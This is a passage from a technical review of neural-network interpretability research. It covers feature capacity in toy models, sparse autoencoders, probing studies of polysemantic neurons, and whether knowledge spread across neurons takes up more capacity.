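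This argument applies beyond the quadratic model, and even to other definitions of capacity. Scherlis and colleagues needed to assume only that more capacity never increases the error and that every division of capacity within the limits corresponds to some set of directions.

In the quadratic model, equal returns mean that nᵢ/Cᵢ has the same value for all features that share. Scherlis and colleagues call this value λ. It is a Lagrange multiplier, a number that enforces a constraint, and the constraint here is that the shares add up to m. Solving for the share gives

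Cᵢ = (k − 1)/(k − 3) · vᵢ/λ − 2/(k − 3),

with any result below 0 replaced by 0 and any result above 1 replaced by 1. The common marginal return is 2λ², so a high λ means that capacity is scarce. Features more important than λ have a whole dimension, and features less important than 2λ/(k − 1) have none.

The phase diagrams from this solution agreed well with those from trained networks with six features and three neurons. Replacing the squares with ReLUs, or with a smoother function called GELU, gave the same general pattern, in which mildly sparse features each received either full capacity or none, and sparser features shared capacity.

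### Removing one of four features

A small example shows what happens to a feature's capacity when the feature is removed. The example has two dimensions, a kurtosis of 5, and four features with importances of 3, 1, 1 and 1. The formula for the share becomes 2vᵢ/λ − 1.

Suppose the important feature has a whole dimension. The three minor features then share the other dimension, so 3(2/λ − 1) = 1, which gives λ = 1.5 and 1/3 of a dimension for each. The assumption holds because the important feature's marginal return is 18 even with a whole dimension, compared with 4.5 for each minor feature.

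In this arrangement, the minor features all lie on one axis, perpendicular to the important feature's direction. Each minor feature contributes an error of 2, compared with 4 if the network ignored it and 0 if it had a whole dimension, so the first third of a dimension removes half of the error.

Removing a feature here means setting its direction to zero and taking its term out of the target. If we remove the important feature and solve again, the three minor features split two dimensions, and their directions form a triangle. Now 3(2/λ − 1) = 2, so λ = 1.2 and each feature's share rises to 2/3.

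If we remove a minor feature instead, the important one keeps its dimension and the two remaining minor features share the other dimension. Then 2(2/λ − 1) = 1, so λ is about 1.33 and each minor feature has a share of 1/2.

| Network | Share of important feature | Share of each minor feature | Error from each minor feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four features | 1 | 1/3 | 2 |
| Without the important feature, before retraining | – | 1/3 | 2 |
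| Without the important feature, after retraining | – | 2/3 | 0.8 |
| Without one minor feature, before retraining | 1 | 1/2 | 1.5 |
| Without one minor feature, after retraining | 1 | 1/2 | 1.33 |

In the rows before retraining, only the bias is corrected and the remaining directions stay as they were. The important feature did not overlap with any other, so deleting it leaves an empty dimension that doesn't help the remaining features until their directions change. The minor feature interfered with two others, so most of the benefit of deleting it appears before retraining.

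Retraining might not make use of the empty dimension. If the important feature had a neuron to itself, deleting the feature leaves that neuron with weights of zero. The neuron's output is zero on every input, and because the output is a square, its gradient is zero too, so ordinary gradient descent would never bring the neuron back into use. Adding small random weights to the neuron would fix this, because the error falls as soon as the minor features begin to spread into the empty dimension.

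How much capacity a removal frees depends on the feature's importance relative to the others, and it can be zero. If the last of the four features had an importance of 0.6 instead of 1, the best network would ignore it, so removing it would not affect the rest. Removing the important feature from that network would give the two features of importance 1 about 0.92 of a dimension each and the previously ignored feature about 0.15. Freed capacity can therefore go to features the network did not represent before, as well as to ones it already represented.

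As in the rotated plane of the first section, the number of neurons that respond to a feature does not affect the values in the table. Rotating all the directions together could change that number, but every value would stay the same.

### Suppressing a feature without freeing its room

The example deletes a feature's direction, but a network can also stop outputting a feature that it still represents. *Hidden not Deleted* (2026) examines this in models that compress sparse features and reconstruct them. In 100 of these models, features A and B had opposite directions on one axis, and changing the bias suppressed the output for B. Restoring the saved bias made B detectable again. B's direction was still there, so the suppression had freed no capacity. Deleting the shared axis would have removed B permanently, but it would also have removed A.

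Another experiment in the same work comes closer to the reallocation that Scherlis and colleagues predict. When B's output no longer counted towards the loss, training the other outputs could still weaken B's representation. We should expect this if a feature with no importance loses its share to the others, but the experiment shows only that the weakening can happen.

The remaining features can also become harder to read when they take up the freed capacity. In the example, the minor features start on one axis and end in a triangle. The network's output adds up the squares and needs no adjustment, but a later layer that reads a particular feature along its old direction would get the wrong value. Masip and colleagues treat a feature's capacity and the quality of its readout separately because a feature can gain capacity and still be misread until the later layers adapt.

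### The gain when many features share

Removing one of four features has a large effect, but real layers probably represent far more features. If a layer represents 1,000 equally important features in 100 dimensions, each has a share of 0.1. Removing one and retraining raises the other shares to about 0.1001.

How much removing features helps the others depends on sparsity. If each feature is active 1% of the time, so that k = 180, the error from each feature starts at about 9.1% of what it would be if the network ignored that feature. Removing one feature lowers the error on each of the others by about 0.1%. Removing 100 features raises each remaining feature's share to 0.11 and lowers its error by about 10%. With k = 5, removing the same 100 features lowers the error by only about 2%.

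Removing a few features important enough to have their own dimensions would free more room than removing many minor ones. But sparsity makes whole dimensions less common. In the example with four features, an importance of 1.5 is enough for a whole dimension when k is 5, but an importance of 3 is needed when k is very large. At k = 180, a feature of importance 2 would have about 0.81 of a dimension and the other three about 0.40 each.

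### Where the predictions may fail

Which features gain capacity when one is removed depends on the model. In the quadratic model, all the features that share dimensions belong to one large block, so retraining can divide the freed capacity among all of them. The ReLU model of Elhage and colleagues tends to form small blocks. When Scherlis and colleagues trained it with six features, shares stayed close to 1/2 over a large range of importance, probably because the features formed opposite pairs. Deleting one member of such a pair immediately gives the other a whole dimension, but the remaining features gain nothing until training breaks up their pairs.

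The solution also assumes that features are independent. If they are correlated, one may help the network reconstruct another, so removing it could do harm. Shi and colleagues describe models by Prieto and colleagues (2026) in which overlaps between correlated features improve their reconstruction. Similarly, Ivanov and colleagues point out that a language model may place the days of the week in a shared plane because their cyclic order is useful. The formula for Cᵢ treats these useful overlaps the same as accidental ones. It also doesn't account for how often two features are active together, so it lowers the shares of two overlapping features even if they never occur in the same input.

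The network has a single layer of neurons and computes only a weighted sum of squares. It never combines two features into a new one, which is most of what later layers in a language model have to do. A spare dimension in this model is therefore weak evidence about computational capacity, and no evidence about how many facts the weights can store, which researchers measure in bits per parameter.

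Even within one layer, the sum of the shares does not determine how well the network performs. In the example, deleting the important feature lowers the sum from 2 to 1 but does not change the error on the other three features.

The formula is even harder to apply to a trained language model, because the denominator includes every feature in the layer. Researchers have to estimate the features and their directions. If they miss a feature, the sum omits its overlaps with the features they found, whose shares will look larger than they are.

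## Evidence from trained language models, and other causes of polysemantic neurons

In a trained language model, unlike in a toy model, researchers have to find the features first. They can choose a property and look for neurons that respond to it, or train a second network to identify candidate features from the activations alone. Researchers have used both methods to find arrangements that resemble those in toy models, but neither method has established that a layer of a language model holds more features than it has dimensions.

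### Probing for chosen features

Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, used the first method on seven models from Pythia, an open family of language models, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They labelled text for more than 100 features, such as its language, its parts of speech and the occupations of the people it mentions. For each feature, they trained linear probes that could use at most k neurons, for different values of k. If a probe with a single neuron does well, that neuron is nearly enough to detect the feature.

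The models are small and old by current standards, but one result is still among the clearest examples of neurons sharing features in a real language model. Gurnee and colleagues took 21 compound words such as "social security", whose parts mean something different on their own, and looked for neurons that respond to the whole compound but not to other pairs containing one of its words. They found many that seemed to do this almost perfectly. But on a wider range of text, the same neurons responded to a huge variety of unrelated phrases. One neuron in the smallest model responded to both "prime factors" and "International Coven", presumably the start of "International Covenant".

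Three such neurons in one layer responded to "social security". Each also responded to other phrases, sometimes more strongly, but the sum of their activations separated "social security" almost perfectly from every other combination of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the data.

A simplified example shows why adding activations works. Suppose a layer has 1,000 neurons, and each phrase activates its own set of three neurons with a strength of 1. There are about 166 million possible sets of three, and each neuron belongs to about half a million of them. When a phrase occurs, the sum over its own three neurons is 3, while the sum over any other set is at most 2. A threshold between 2 and 3 therefore identifies the phrase, even though every neuron is extremely polysemantic. This requires that no two of these features are active together, which holds because each position in a text can complete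 only one two-word phrase.

The result doesn't show that the layer held more features than it had neurons. Shi and colleagues point out that the study did not try to show this, and that "social security" could be a combination of simpler features, each with its own neuron.

Gurnee and colleagues discuss this ambiguity. A model could represent living female footballers with three neurons, one for being alive, one for being female and one for football. A one-neuron probe would then do badly and a three-neuron probe well, as in superposition. Researchers can detect when a feature is instead a union of narrower ones, such as "athlete" made up of separate neurons for each sport, because only one of the neurons responds to each athlete. They have no such check for combinations like the footballer example, where all the neurons respond together.

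The weights also provide evidence, though it is more indirect. In an idealised model, neurons that share many phrases need large input weights and large negative biases so that partial matches don't activate them. Gurnee and colleagues found this pattern mostly in early layers, and concluded that roughly the first quarter of the layers use substantially more superposition than the rest.

### The French neuron

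In the middle layers, Gurnee and colleagues found neurons that each seemed to represent a single feature. Some responded almost exclusively to French text, to code in the programming language Go or to US patent documents. To test what such a neuron contributes, the researchers fixed its activation at zero and measured the change in the model's loss, which is the model's average error in predicting the next token. Removing the French neuron from the 70-million-parameter model raised the loss on French text by 8%, while removing one French neuron from the 6.9-billion-parameter model raised it by only 0.2%.

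The larger model has about 43 times as many neurons, and the effect was 40 times smaller. Two models are too few to establish a rule, but the difference is a reason not to assume that a large model represents a feature only in the neuron dedicated to it.

The loss on other kinds of text barely changed, as the allocation model in the previous section predicts for a feature with its own dimension. Gurnee and colleagues did not retrain the models, so the experiment doesn't show whether the freed neuron would have been useful.

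It is also hard to prove that a neuron responds to only one thing. The French neuron responded to French names in text written in other languages, and many of the code neurons did not activate on comments within code. Another neuron appeared to detect the titles of research papers and scored above 0.95 out of 1 on that test. When the researchers counted its activations, fewer than half were on paper titles and the rest were on section headings. The test missed this because section headings are rare in randomly chosen text.

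### Estimating unknown feature directions

A probe can find only features that someone has thought to look for. Sparse autoencoders avoid this restriction by estimating feature directions from unlabelled activations.

The autoencoder receives the activations h of one layer and computes a value for each of a large number of candidate features,

fᵢ = ReLU(uᵢ · h + bᵢ).

It then tries to rebuild the activations from these values, as ĥ = c + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …, where c is a constant vector. The directions dᵢ are the estimated feature directions, and together they form a dictionary. In the version that *Scaling Monosemanticity* describes, training adjusts all the weights to reduce the average of

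‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ‖dᵢ‖.

The first term measures how badly the dictionary reconstructs the activations. The second penalizes using many entries at once, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty includes the length ‖dᵢ‖ because training could otherwise shrink the penalty by making the values tiny and the directions very long.

The autoencoder reverses the toy model's task. It starts with the compressed activations and must recover both the features and their directions. It can succeed only if each activation vector is a sum of a few of these directions.

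Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic applied the method to a one-layer language model in *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023). The entries they found included ones for DNA sequences, Arabic script and legal terminology. Eight months later, Templeton and colleagues, also at Anthropic, extended the method to Claude 3 Sonnet in *Scaling Monosemanticity*. They used activations from the middle of the model's residual stream, the running total to which each layer adds its output.

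Many of the entries were abstract. One responded to both descriptions and pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge, although the team had trained the autoencoder only on text. Some entries responded to the same concept in several languages. Changing an entry's value could push the model's output towards the matching concept, so at least some of the directions affect what the model does.

### Why 34 million entries are not 34 million features

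Templeton and colleagues trained three dictionaries with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million entries. On average, fewer than 300 entries were active on each token, and each dictionary explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations. The researchers chose the size of the largest dictionary before training, so it is not a count of the features in that layer. An autoencoder with more entries than the layer has dimensions will produce more directions than dimensions whatever the activations contain.

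The team called a dictionary entry dead if it was never active on a sample of ten million tokens. By this test, about 2% of the smallest dictionary was dead, 35% of the middle one and 65% of the largest, which left roughly 1 million, 2.7 million and 12 million live entries. These figures aren't feature counts, because a working entry could look dead if its feature occurs less than once in ten million tokens.

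Live entries can outnumber features because the training objective sometimes rewards splitting one feature into several. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment by Makelov and colleagues (2025) with artificial data that contained only two features. A randomly constructed dictionary of 1,000 entries had a lower training loss than the best dictionary of two. In GPT-2 small, the same researchers found a simple yes-or-no property spread across at least ten entries.

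The penalty can also combine features that the model represents separately. Suppose a layer represents "starts with S" and "is the word *short*" along perpendicular directions of length 1. If each has its own entry, the word "short" activates both and the penalty is 2λ. The sum of the two directions has length √2, so a single entry pointing along it reconstructs the same activations for a penalty of 1.41λ. The entry for words starting with S can then stay inactive on "short". Chanin and colleagues (2025), whose work Shi and colleagues summarise, found this case in the language model Gemma-2-2B and call it absorption.

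Other tests suggest that dictionary entries are not basic units. Leask and colleagues (2025) trained a second autoencoder on the 49,152 directions of a GPT-2 dictionary. It had 2,304 entries, with about four active per direction, and explained 55% of the variance in those directions. Shi and colleagues also quote a warning from the Gemma Scope team, which released a large public collection of dictionaries, that finding 30 million entries would not show that there are 30 million features, because many of the entries probably overlap.

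A dictionary can also contain too few features. Templeton and colleagues describe their set of features as incomplete, and it left up to 35% of the variance in the activations unexplained.

Missing a feature makes the capacity estimates for the other features too high, as the previous section noted, while splitting a feature makes its own estimate too low. If a dictionary contains two copies of the same direction, neither copy's estimate can exceed 1/2, even if the model gives the underlying feature a whole dimension.

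### Dictionaries with random directions

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested how often autoencoders find the right directions when the answer is known. They placed 3,200 features along random directions in 100 dimensions, with an average of 20 active at a time, and trained dictionaries with 3,200 entries. They counted a feature as recovered if some entry had a cosine similarity of more than 0.8 with it. (Cosine similarity is the dot product of two directions scaled to length 1.)

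When all features were equally common, three of the four types of autoencoder explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features (3 out of 3,200 in one case). The fourth type, TopK, recovered 99.9% of them. It keeps a fixed number of entries active on every input, which limited the other solutions it could reach.

The artificial layer had little room to spare, since the sparse recovery formula from the section on toy models, k log(d/k), gives about 100 dimensions for 20 active features out of 3,200. TopK still found the features' directions.

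With a more realistic mixture of common and rare features, every type explained 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features, and the others recovered between 7% and 9%. Nearly all the recovered features were among the most common. This is a serious problem for measuring capacity, because the toy models predict that rare features are the most likely to share dimensions.

Nobody knows the true features in a language model, so Korznikov and colleagues used deliberately restricted dictionaries for comparison. In one version, the directions stayed at their random starting values. In another, they could change but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with those values. A third fixed the weights that determine when each entry is active. The main tests used activations from the middle of Gemma-2-2B and dictionaries of 73,728 entries.

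| Test | Restricted dictionaries | Fully trained dictionaries |
|---|---|---|
| Share of variance explained | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| How well written descriptions predict when entries are active | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Detecting a named concept from a single entry | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Making targeted edits to the model's output | 0.73 | 0.72 |

If these tests measured whether a dictionary has found the model's own features, the fully trained dictionaries should have scored much higher. A good score is therefore weak evidence that an entry corresponds to a feature.

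Restricting entries to a cosine similarity of 0.8 still leaves a good deal of room for learning, though. Since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1, an entry can keep a similarity of 0.8 with its starting direction and also reach 0.6 with any one perpendicular direction. Shi and colleagues add that the autoencoder could still train its other parts in every version, and that the editing test was uninformative at two other sites, where trained and restricted dictionaries both scored about 0.5.

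Trained dictionaries do better on some stricter tests. Makelov and colleagues used a task in which GPT-2 small must identify who received an object. When they tried to change the model's answer by editing only a few dictionary entries, trained dictionaries worked markedly better than dictionaries with random directions. Karvonen and colleagues (2024) used models trained on chess games, where the position of every piece is known. The best dictionaries scored 0.85 for reconstructing the board, compared with 0.01 for dictionaries fitted to an untrained network. Linear probes on the trained network scored 0.98, so the dictionaries captured real information about the board but missed some of it.

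Sparse autoencoders therefore provide good evidence that language models contain meaningful directions that don't coincide with single neurons, but much weaker evidence about how many there are. The method assumes superposition and returns a dictionary even when that assumption is false.

### Loss and the width of a model

If overlapping features cause much of a model's error, the error should shrink predictably as the model gets wider. Liu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, which Shi and colleagues review. Liu's group argues that loss should fall in proportion to 1/m, where m is the width, in toy models that represent many more features than they have dimensions.

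The squared dot products of a length-1 direction with the m axes add up to 1. If the direction is equally likely to point anywhere, each of them averages 1/m, and so does its squared dot product with any other feature direction. Doubling the width m therefore halves the average squared interference between two features.

The average squared overlap between random directions is close to the lowest possible. For 50,000 features in 4,000 dimensions, it is 0.00025, and the bound from the section on toy models shows that no arrangement can go below about 0.00023.

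Liu and colleagues tested the prediction on open language models and found that the part of the loss that depends on width was inversely proportional to width to the power 0.91 ± 0.04. Each doubling of width would then reduce that part by about 47%, close to the 50% that the theory predicts. If the 0.04 is one standard error, the predicted exponent of 1 is more than two standard errors away.

The comparison has larger limitations than this gap. Liu and colleagues treated each token in the vocabulary as a feature and measured overlaps only in the output head, the final matrix that turns activations into a score for every token. In a model with 50,000 tokens and 4,000 dimensions, at most 4,000 token directions can be mutually perpendicular there, so some must overlap. The study did not measure whether the intermediate layers are equally crowded. Wider models also tend to have more layers and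 more parameters, which reduce loss too.

The prediction also depends on how common the features are. If the frequency of the i-th most common feature is proportional to i^−α and α is large enough, the toy model's exponent approaches 2(α − 1) instead of 1. Measured token frequencies have an α of about 1, and Liu and colleagues conclude that the 1/m prediction should apply at that value.

Even if the theory is right about language models, it doesn't imply that deleting a few features would help much. In the example with 50,000 features, deleting 1,000 rarely active ones lowers the smallest possible average overlap by only 0.2%.

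In the toy models, superposition also makes networks vulnerable to small, deliberately chosen input changes, but the evidence from larger networks is mixed. According to Shi and colleagues, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) trained small classifiers with a narrow layer and found that successful attacks disappeared once the layer had as many dimensions as there were classes. In larger image models, the attacks matched the overlaps more closely when the layer was narrower, but again the researchers measured overlaps only at the output. Two other groups tried to estimate how many features networks had after being trained to resist attacks. Gorton and Lewis (2025) interpret their results as a sign of fewer features, while Bereska and colleagues (2025) found that their estimate could go up.

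### Polysemantic neurons in layers with room to spare

A layer can also have polysemantic neurons when it has enough neurons to represent each feature separately. For example, the rotation described in the first section makes individual neurons respond to several features but keeps the feature directions perpendicular.

A study of the language model BERT shows that a list of a neuron's apparent meanings can reveal little in such cases. Shi and colleagues report that Bolukbasi and colleagues (2021) asked people to look for patterns in sets of sentences that most strongly activated single coordinates of the model's final layer. People found a pattern in 80% of the sets, and an average of 2.5 different patterns per coordinate across four collections of text. They also found a pattern in 82% of the sets for random directions in the same space, compared with 14% of sets of randomly chosen sentences.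 The coordinates therefore had several apparent meanings, but almost any other direction would too.

Chance is another cause of polysemantic neurons, and it can make feature directions overlap even when there are enough neurons for every feature. *What Causes Polysemanticity?* (Lecomte and colleagues, 2024) describes the process. At the start of training, every feature has small random connections to all the neurons and is by chance closest to one. Some forms of training, such as those that penalise activity or add noise, then tend to concentrate the feature on that neuron. Two features that start closest to the same neuron can both become concentrated on it and stay there, even though other neurons are free. Lecomte and colleagues demonstrated this in simplified models with at least as many neurons as features, and Shi and colleagues report observing it in trained models too.

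If each of d features were assigned to one of m neurons at random, the expected number of such collisions, counted as pairs of features that share a neuron, would be d(d − 1)/(2m). For 100 features and 1,000 neurons, this is about 5 pairs, even though there are ten times as many neurons as features. The layer would need 10,000 neurons to reduce the expected number to half a pair.

With 1,000 features and 1,000 neurons, about 26% of the neurons would have two or more features and 37% would have none. Training may separate some of the features that share a neuron, so these figures are closer to an upper limit. Still, a layer could have hundreds of polysemantic neurons and hundreds of idle ones at the same time. If the features on each neuron had directions of equal length, all the features' shares would add up to only about 632 of the 1,000 available dimensions.

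Researchers could therefore use the total of the shares to tell whether chance or scarcity made neurons polysemantic, but to measure it they need a complete list of the language model's features, which they don't have.

Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger showed in *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models* (2022) that the degree of polysemanticity also depends on which solution training reaches. They made toy models more monosemantic without increasing the loss, by steering training towards a different local minimum, a solution that small changes to the weights cannot improve. Some of the polysemanticity was therefore unnecessary. Giving the models more neurons per layer also made them more monosemantic, but required more computation.

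The more monosemantic solutions had moderately negative biases. Negative biases are therefore a less certain sign of superposition than Gurnee and colleagues suggest in their analysis of early layers, although they also looked for large input weights.

Neurons may also become polysemantic because the network spreads each feature over several neurons to protect it against noise during training.

### From polysemantic neurons to a shortage of capacity

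These other causes undermine the inference from "this neuron is polysemantic" to "this network is short of capacity". They also change what we should expect when someone deletes one of the neuron's features:

| Why the neuron is polysemantic | Do the features' directions overlap? | Is there unused width? | What deleting one feature does |
|---|---|---|---|
| More features than dimensions | Yes | Little or none | Reduces interference and frees room that other features may use after retraining |
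| Rotated axes, with enough dimensions | No | Possibly | Leaves an empty dimension that no other feature needed |
| Chance collision, with enough neurons | Yes | Yes | Reduces interference for the other features on the same neuron |

If features share a neuron by chance, deleting one could help the others, but so could moving it to an idle neuron. The benefit would come from separating the features, so the network would not have to lose any of them.

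Monosemantic neurons do not imply that a network has enough capacity, either. The densest toy models of Elhage and colleagues were short of capacity even though all their neurons were monosemantic.

Comparing models of different sizes might help to separate the causes. If a shortage of neurons is responsible and the set of features stays the same, each neuron should represent fewer features as a network grows. Gurnee and colleagues found that larger Pythia models did represent features with fewer neurons on average, especially programming languages and facts about people. But compound words and parts of speech needed about as many neurons in the largest models as in the smallest. Some features seemed to need more, perhaps because a large model can replace one general neuron for words in capitals with separate neurons for abbreviations, constants in code and shouting. Larger models may also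 use their extra neurons for new features, in which case their neurons could remain polysemantic at any size.

A more direct test is to add neurons without adding weights. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment in which Kong and colleagues (2026) split neurons into several sparser ones while keeping the number of non-zero weights fixed. On logical tasks, this made the neurons less polysemantic and improved accuracy, with the largest gains in networks whose neurons had to represent many features. The result is consistent with a shortage of neurons causing polysemanticity, and Kong and colleagues attribute the gains to fewer collisions between features. But splitting the neurons at random worked nearly as well as splitting them by feature, and most of the networks were far smaller than a language model.

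Shi and colleagues conclude that nobody has measured how much of the polysemanticity in language models comes from scarcity and how much from the other causes.

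## Whether knowledge spread over many neurons takes up more capacity

If a network gains most by forgetting knowledge that involves many neurons, such knowledge must take up more capacity than the rest. The research literature doesn't seem to contain a standard statement of this claim, but a good argument for it is that a neuron produces only one number per input, and all the features that use the neuron compete for that number. Knowledge that involves 100 neurons adds to the competition in all of them, so forgetting it should reduce interference in 100 places, compared with one place for knowledge that involves a single neuron.

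Whether spread-out knowledge takes up more capacity depends on what "spread" means. It can mean that many neurons help represent a single feature, that the knowledge fills several independent directions, that the network keeps redundant copies of it, or that the network uses it on many kinds of input. Knowledge can have any of these properties without the others, and they require different amounts of capacity.

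### One feature on many neurons

Suppose a layer has four neurons and four features, each with its own neuron. We add a fifth feature along either (½, ½, ½, ½), which uses all four neurons, or (1, 0, 0, 0), which uses only the first. Either way, all five feature directions have length 1.

The spread version has a dot product of ½ with each of the other four directions, and the squares add up to 4 × ¼ = 1. The localised version has a dot product of 1 with the first feature and 0 with the rest, so the squares also add up to 1. The formula for feature capacity therefore gives the new feature 1/(1 + 1) = ½ of a dimension in both cases.

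The same would happen with any other direction, because the squared coordinates of a length-1 direction always add up to 1. More generally, if d features of length 1 are balanced across m dimensions, every new direction has a total squared overlap of d/m with them. The argument about 100 neurons is wrong because it is based on how many neurons are involved, without accounting for how strongly the feature uses each one. A feature spread evenly over 100 neurons has only a hundredth of its squared length on each.

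The two versions do affect the other features differently:

| | Fifth feature on all four neurons | Fifth feature on the first neuron |
|---|---|---|
| Total squared overlap with the others | 1 | 1 |
| Share of the fifth feature | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Share of the first feature | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Share of each of the other three | 0.8 | 1 |
| Sum of all five shares | 3.7 | 4 |

The spread version takes 0.2 of a dimension from each of four features, or 0.8 in total, while the localised version takes 0.5 from a single feature. The spread version takes more only because this measure is based on reading each feature along its own direction. If the features are uncorrelated and equally variable, the fractions of variance that the best linear readouts explain add up to exactly 4 in both versions. The fifth feature contributes ½ to the total in both, so the other four lose ½ between them wherever the fifth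 direction points.

The choice matters more when a later layer has to tell the features apart. In the localised version, the activations are (1, 0, 0, 0) whether the first or the fifth feature is active, so no readout can distinguish the two. In the spread version, if only one feature is active, at value 1, its own readout is 1 and every other readout is at most ½, so a threshold of 0.75 identifies it. The threshold can fail when two features are active, because the first and second features together also raise the fifth readout to 1.

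In wider layers, more features can be active at once before interference causes an error. A feature spread evenly over 100 neurons has a dot product of 0.1 with each axis, so ten of the other features must be active together to raise its readout to 1. This agrees with the square-root limit that Ivanitskiy and colleagues proved for well-arranged directions.

If activations could be negative, the fifth feature could also have pointed the opposite way along the first axis, like the opposite pairs in the toy models, and a readout could have told it from the first feature by its sign. This arrangement isn't possible for ReLU neurons, because their activations are never negative.

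For forgetting, the example suggests the opposite of the original claim. When one feature is active at a time, the threshold already stops the spread feature from causing false readings of the other four, so deleting it would help them very little. Deleting the localised feature would stop it from being confused with the first feature.

As with the rotated plane in the first section, rotation can change how many neurons each direction involves. Rotating all five directions together leaves every share the same, but it can align the fifth direction with the first axis, so that it involves only one neuron, and make each of the other four involve every neuron.

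### Independent directions and redundant copies

Knowledge of a subject usually consists of many features, and the more features it has, the more feature capacity it uses, however many neurons it involves. If it has 50 features whose directions are perpendicular to each other and to everything else, it takes up 50 dimensions. In a layer where ten features share each dimension on average, it takes up about five.

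Redundant copies of a feature don't necessarily take up extra capacity. Suppose three neurons all respond equally to the same feature. Its direction is (1, 1, 1)/√3, a single direction in a three-dimensional space. Other features can use the two perpendicular dimensions, so the copies take up extra capacity only if those dimensions stay empty.

A network might use three neurons to carry copies of one feature, rather than three independent features, to protect against noise. If one neuron fails, the other two still contain the copied feature's value, whereas two neurons couldn't preserve the values of three independent features. Fully protecting the copied feature requires giving up some of the layer's capacity for other features.

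Marshall and Kirchner (2024), in *Understanding polysemanticity in neural networks through coding theory*, calculated this trade-off for dropout, a training method that sets a random fraction D of the neurons to zero. Let C be the amount of information a layer could carry without noise. If the network's code has no redundancy, only about C(1 − D)ᴺ survives N layers of dropout. With an error-correcting code, about C(1 − D) survives all N layers. With 20% dropout and ten layers, about 11% of C survives without redundancy and 80% with it. In this example, redundancy takes up a fifth of the noiseless capacity but lets more than seven times as much information through when neurons fail.

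They also looked for signs of redundancy in trained networks. If neurons repeat each other's information, a layer's activations vary along relatively few directions, so the variances along its principal axes fall steeply when sorted from largest to smallest. In a network trained to reconstruct images, the decline was steeper in the early and late layers than in the middle, and generally became steeper as the dropout rate increased. In the large language model they examined, the decline stayed fairly gradual at every depth, which suggests little redundancy by this measure. But the measure covers a whole layer, so it can't show whether the model has backup copies of a particular fact.

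*Journey to the Center of the Knowledge Neurons* (2023) describes a search for pairs of neurons in which at least one must be active for a language model to get a single fact right. The paper counts two neurons as storing the same knowledge if suppressing both greatly lowers the probability of the right answer. This is evidence that each neuron can back up the other, but it doesn't show that the fact takes up twice as much capacity, because either neuron may also respond to other things.

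Two neurons for one feature may also do different jobs. In *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models*, Jermyn and colleagues describe such pairs, which together separate likely signals from likely interference and then recover the signal's strength. A small example shows how this can work. Suppose readings below 0.3 are usually interference. One ReLU neuron with a bias of −0.3 removes them, but it also lowers a true reading of 1 to 0.7. The combination

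4 ReLU(x − 0.3) − 3 ReLU(x − 0.4)

is zero for readings up to 0.3 and equals x for every reading of 0.4 or more. The second neuron therefore makes the feature more accurate. Knowledge of this kind does use more neurons, and forgetting it could free both of them if neither had another use.

### Knowledge used on many kinds of input

A feature that is active more often interferes more, because it causes errors in overlapping features on more inputs. Leaving it out would also cause errors on more inputs. Both effects favor giving it more capacity during training.

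We can see this with the two 0-or-1 features and single dimension from the section on toy models. Suppose the features are equally important and independent, and the second is active 5% of the time. Dropping the second feature gives a loss of 0.05. Sharing the dimension gives a loss of 2p₁p₂, where p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities that the features are active. If the first feature is active 20% of the time, the loss from sharing is 2 × 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.02, so sharing is better. If the first is active 60% of the time, the loss from sharing is 0.06, so the best choice is to give the first feature the whole dimension and drop the second.

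Marshall and Kirchner's theory gives a similar result for many features. If a feature is active with probability p and its value contains H bits of information when it is active, the fraction of a neuron's capacity that an ideal code would need for it is

R = p + h(p)/H,

where h(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) is the information needed to record whether the feature is active. With H = 16, a feature active 1% of the time needs about 0.015 of a neuron, and one active 10% of the time needs about 0.13. Marshall and Kirchner found that the simpler formula R = p, which holds approximately when H is large, was a good fit to the number of dimensions per feature in the toy models of Elhage and colleagues. The exceptions were settings where training had stayed in one of the regular geometric arrangements.

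The variety of inputs that activate a feature matters as well as their number. Suppose one feature is active only in legal documents and another is equally common but active in every kind of text. The legal feature can share a direction with a feature that is active only in computer code, since the two will almost never be active together. The general feature will sometimes be active together with the code feature, or with any other, so sharing a direction would sometimes cause interference.

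Knowledge that a network uses on many inputs takes up more feature capacity, but it doesn't necessarily involve more neurons. In the toy models with five neurons, the rarest features each involved twice as many neurons as the most common ones and had half as much capacity. Removing widely used knowledge would free the most capacity, but it would also hurt the network's performance on the most inputs.

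Neurons that are active in too many patterns can also limit an associative memory, a network that stores patterns of activity and restores them from incomplete versions. *Full solution for the storage of correlated memories in an autoassociative memory* (2007) describes such a network with too many similar patterns to retrieve reliably. Removing the 40 most informative neurons, which were those active in many patterns, raised retrieval to about 80%, but only by discarding information. Adding five new neurons for each pattern, active only in that pattern, let the network retrieve the full set without removing anything.

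### Composition and superposition

In *Distributed Representations*, Olah (2023) distinguishes two reasons why several neurons might represent one object. The object may have several properties, each with its own neuron, which Olah calls composition. Or it may share its neurons with unrelated objects, which is superposition. He uses examples by Thorpe (1989), in which neurons that are either on or off represent coloured shapes.

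Suppose there are four colours and four shapes, which make 16 possible objects. A local code has one neuron for each object. A compositional code has one neuron for each colour and one for each shape, so a red square activates the "red" and "square" neurons. A dense code gives each object its own pattern of activity across the same four neurons, just as four binary digits can represent 16 numbers.

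| Code | Neurons in total | Neurons needed to identify one object | Total neurons per object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local | 16 | 1 | 1 |
| Compositional | 8 | 2 | 0.5 |
| Dense | 4 | 4 | 0.25 |

As each object's representation becomes more spread out, it takes up less room, and forgetting the object frees less. In the local code, forgetting the red square frees a neuron. In the compositional code, it frees nothing, because the neurons for "red" and "square" are still needed to represent six other objects. In the dense code, the network could use only three neurons if it forgot eight of the 16 objects and rearranged the remaining patterns.

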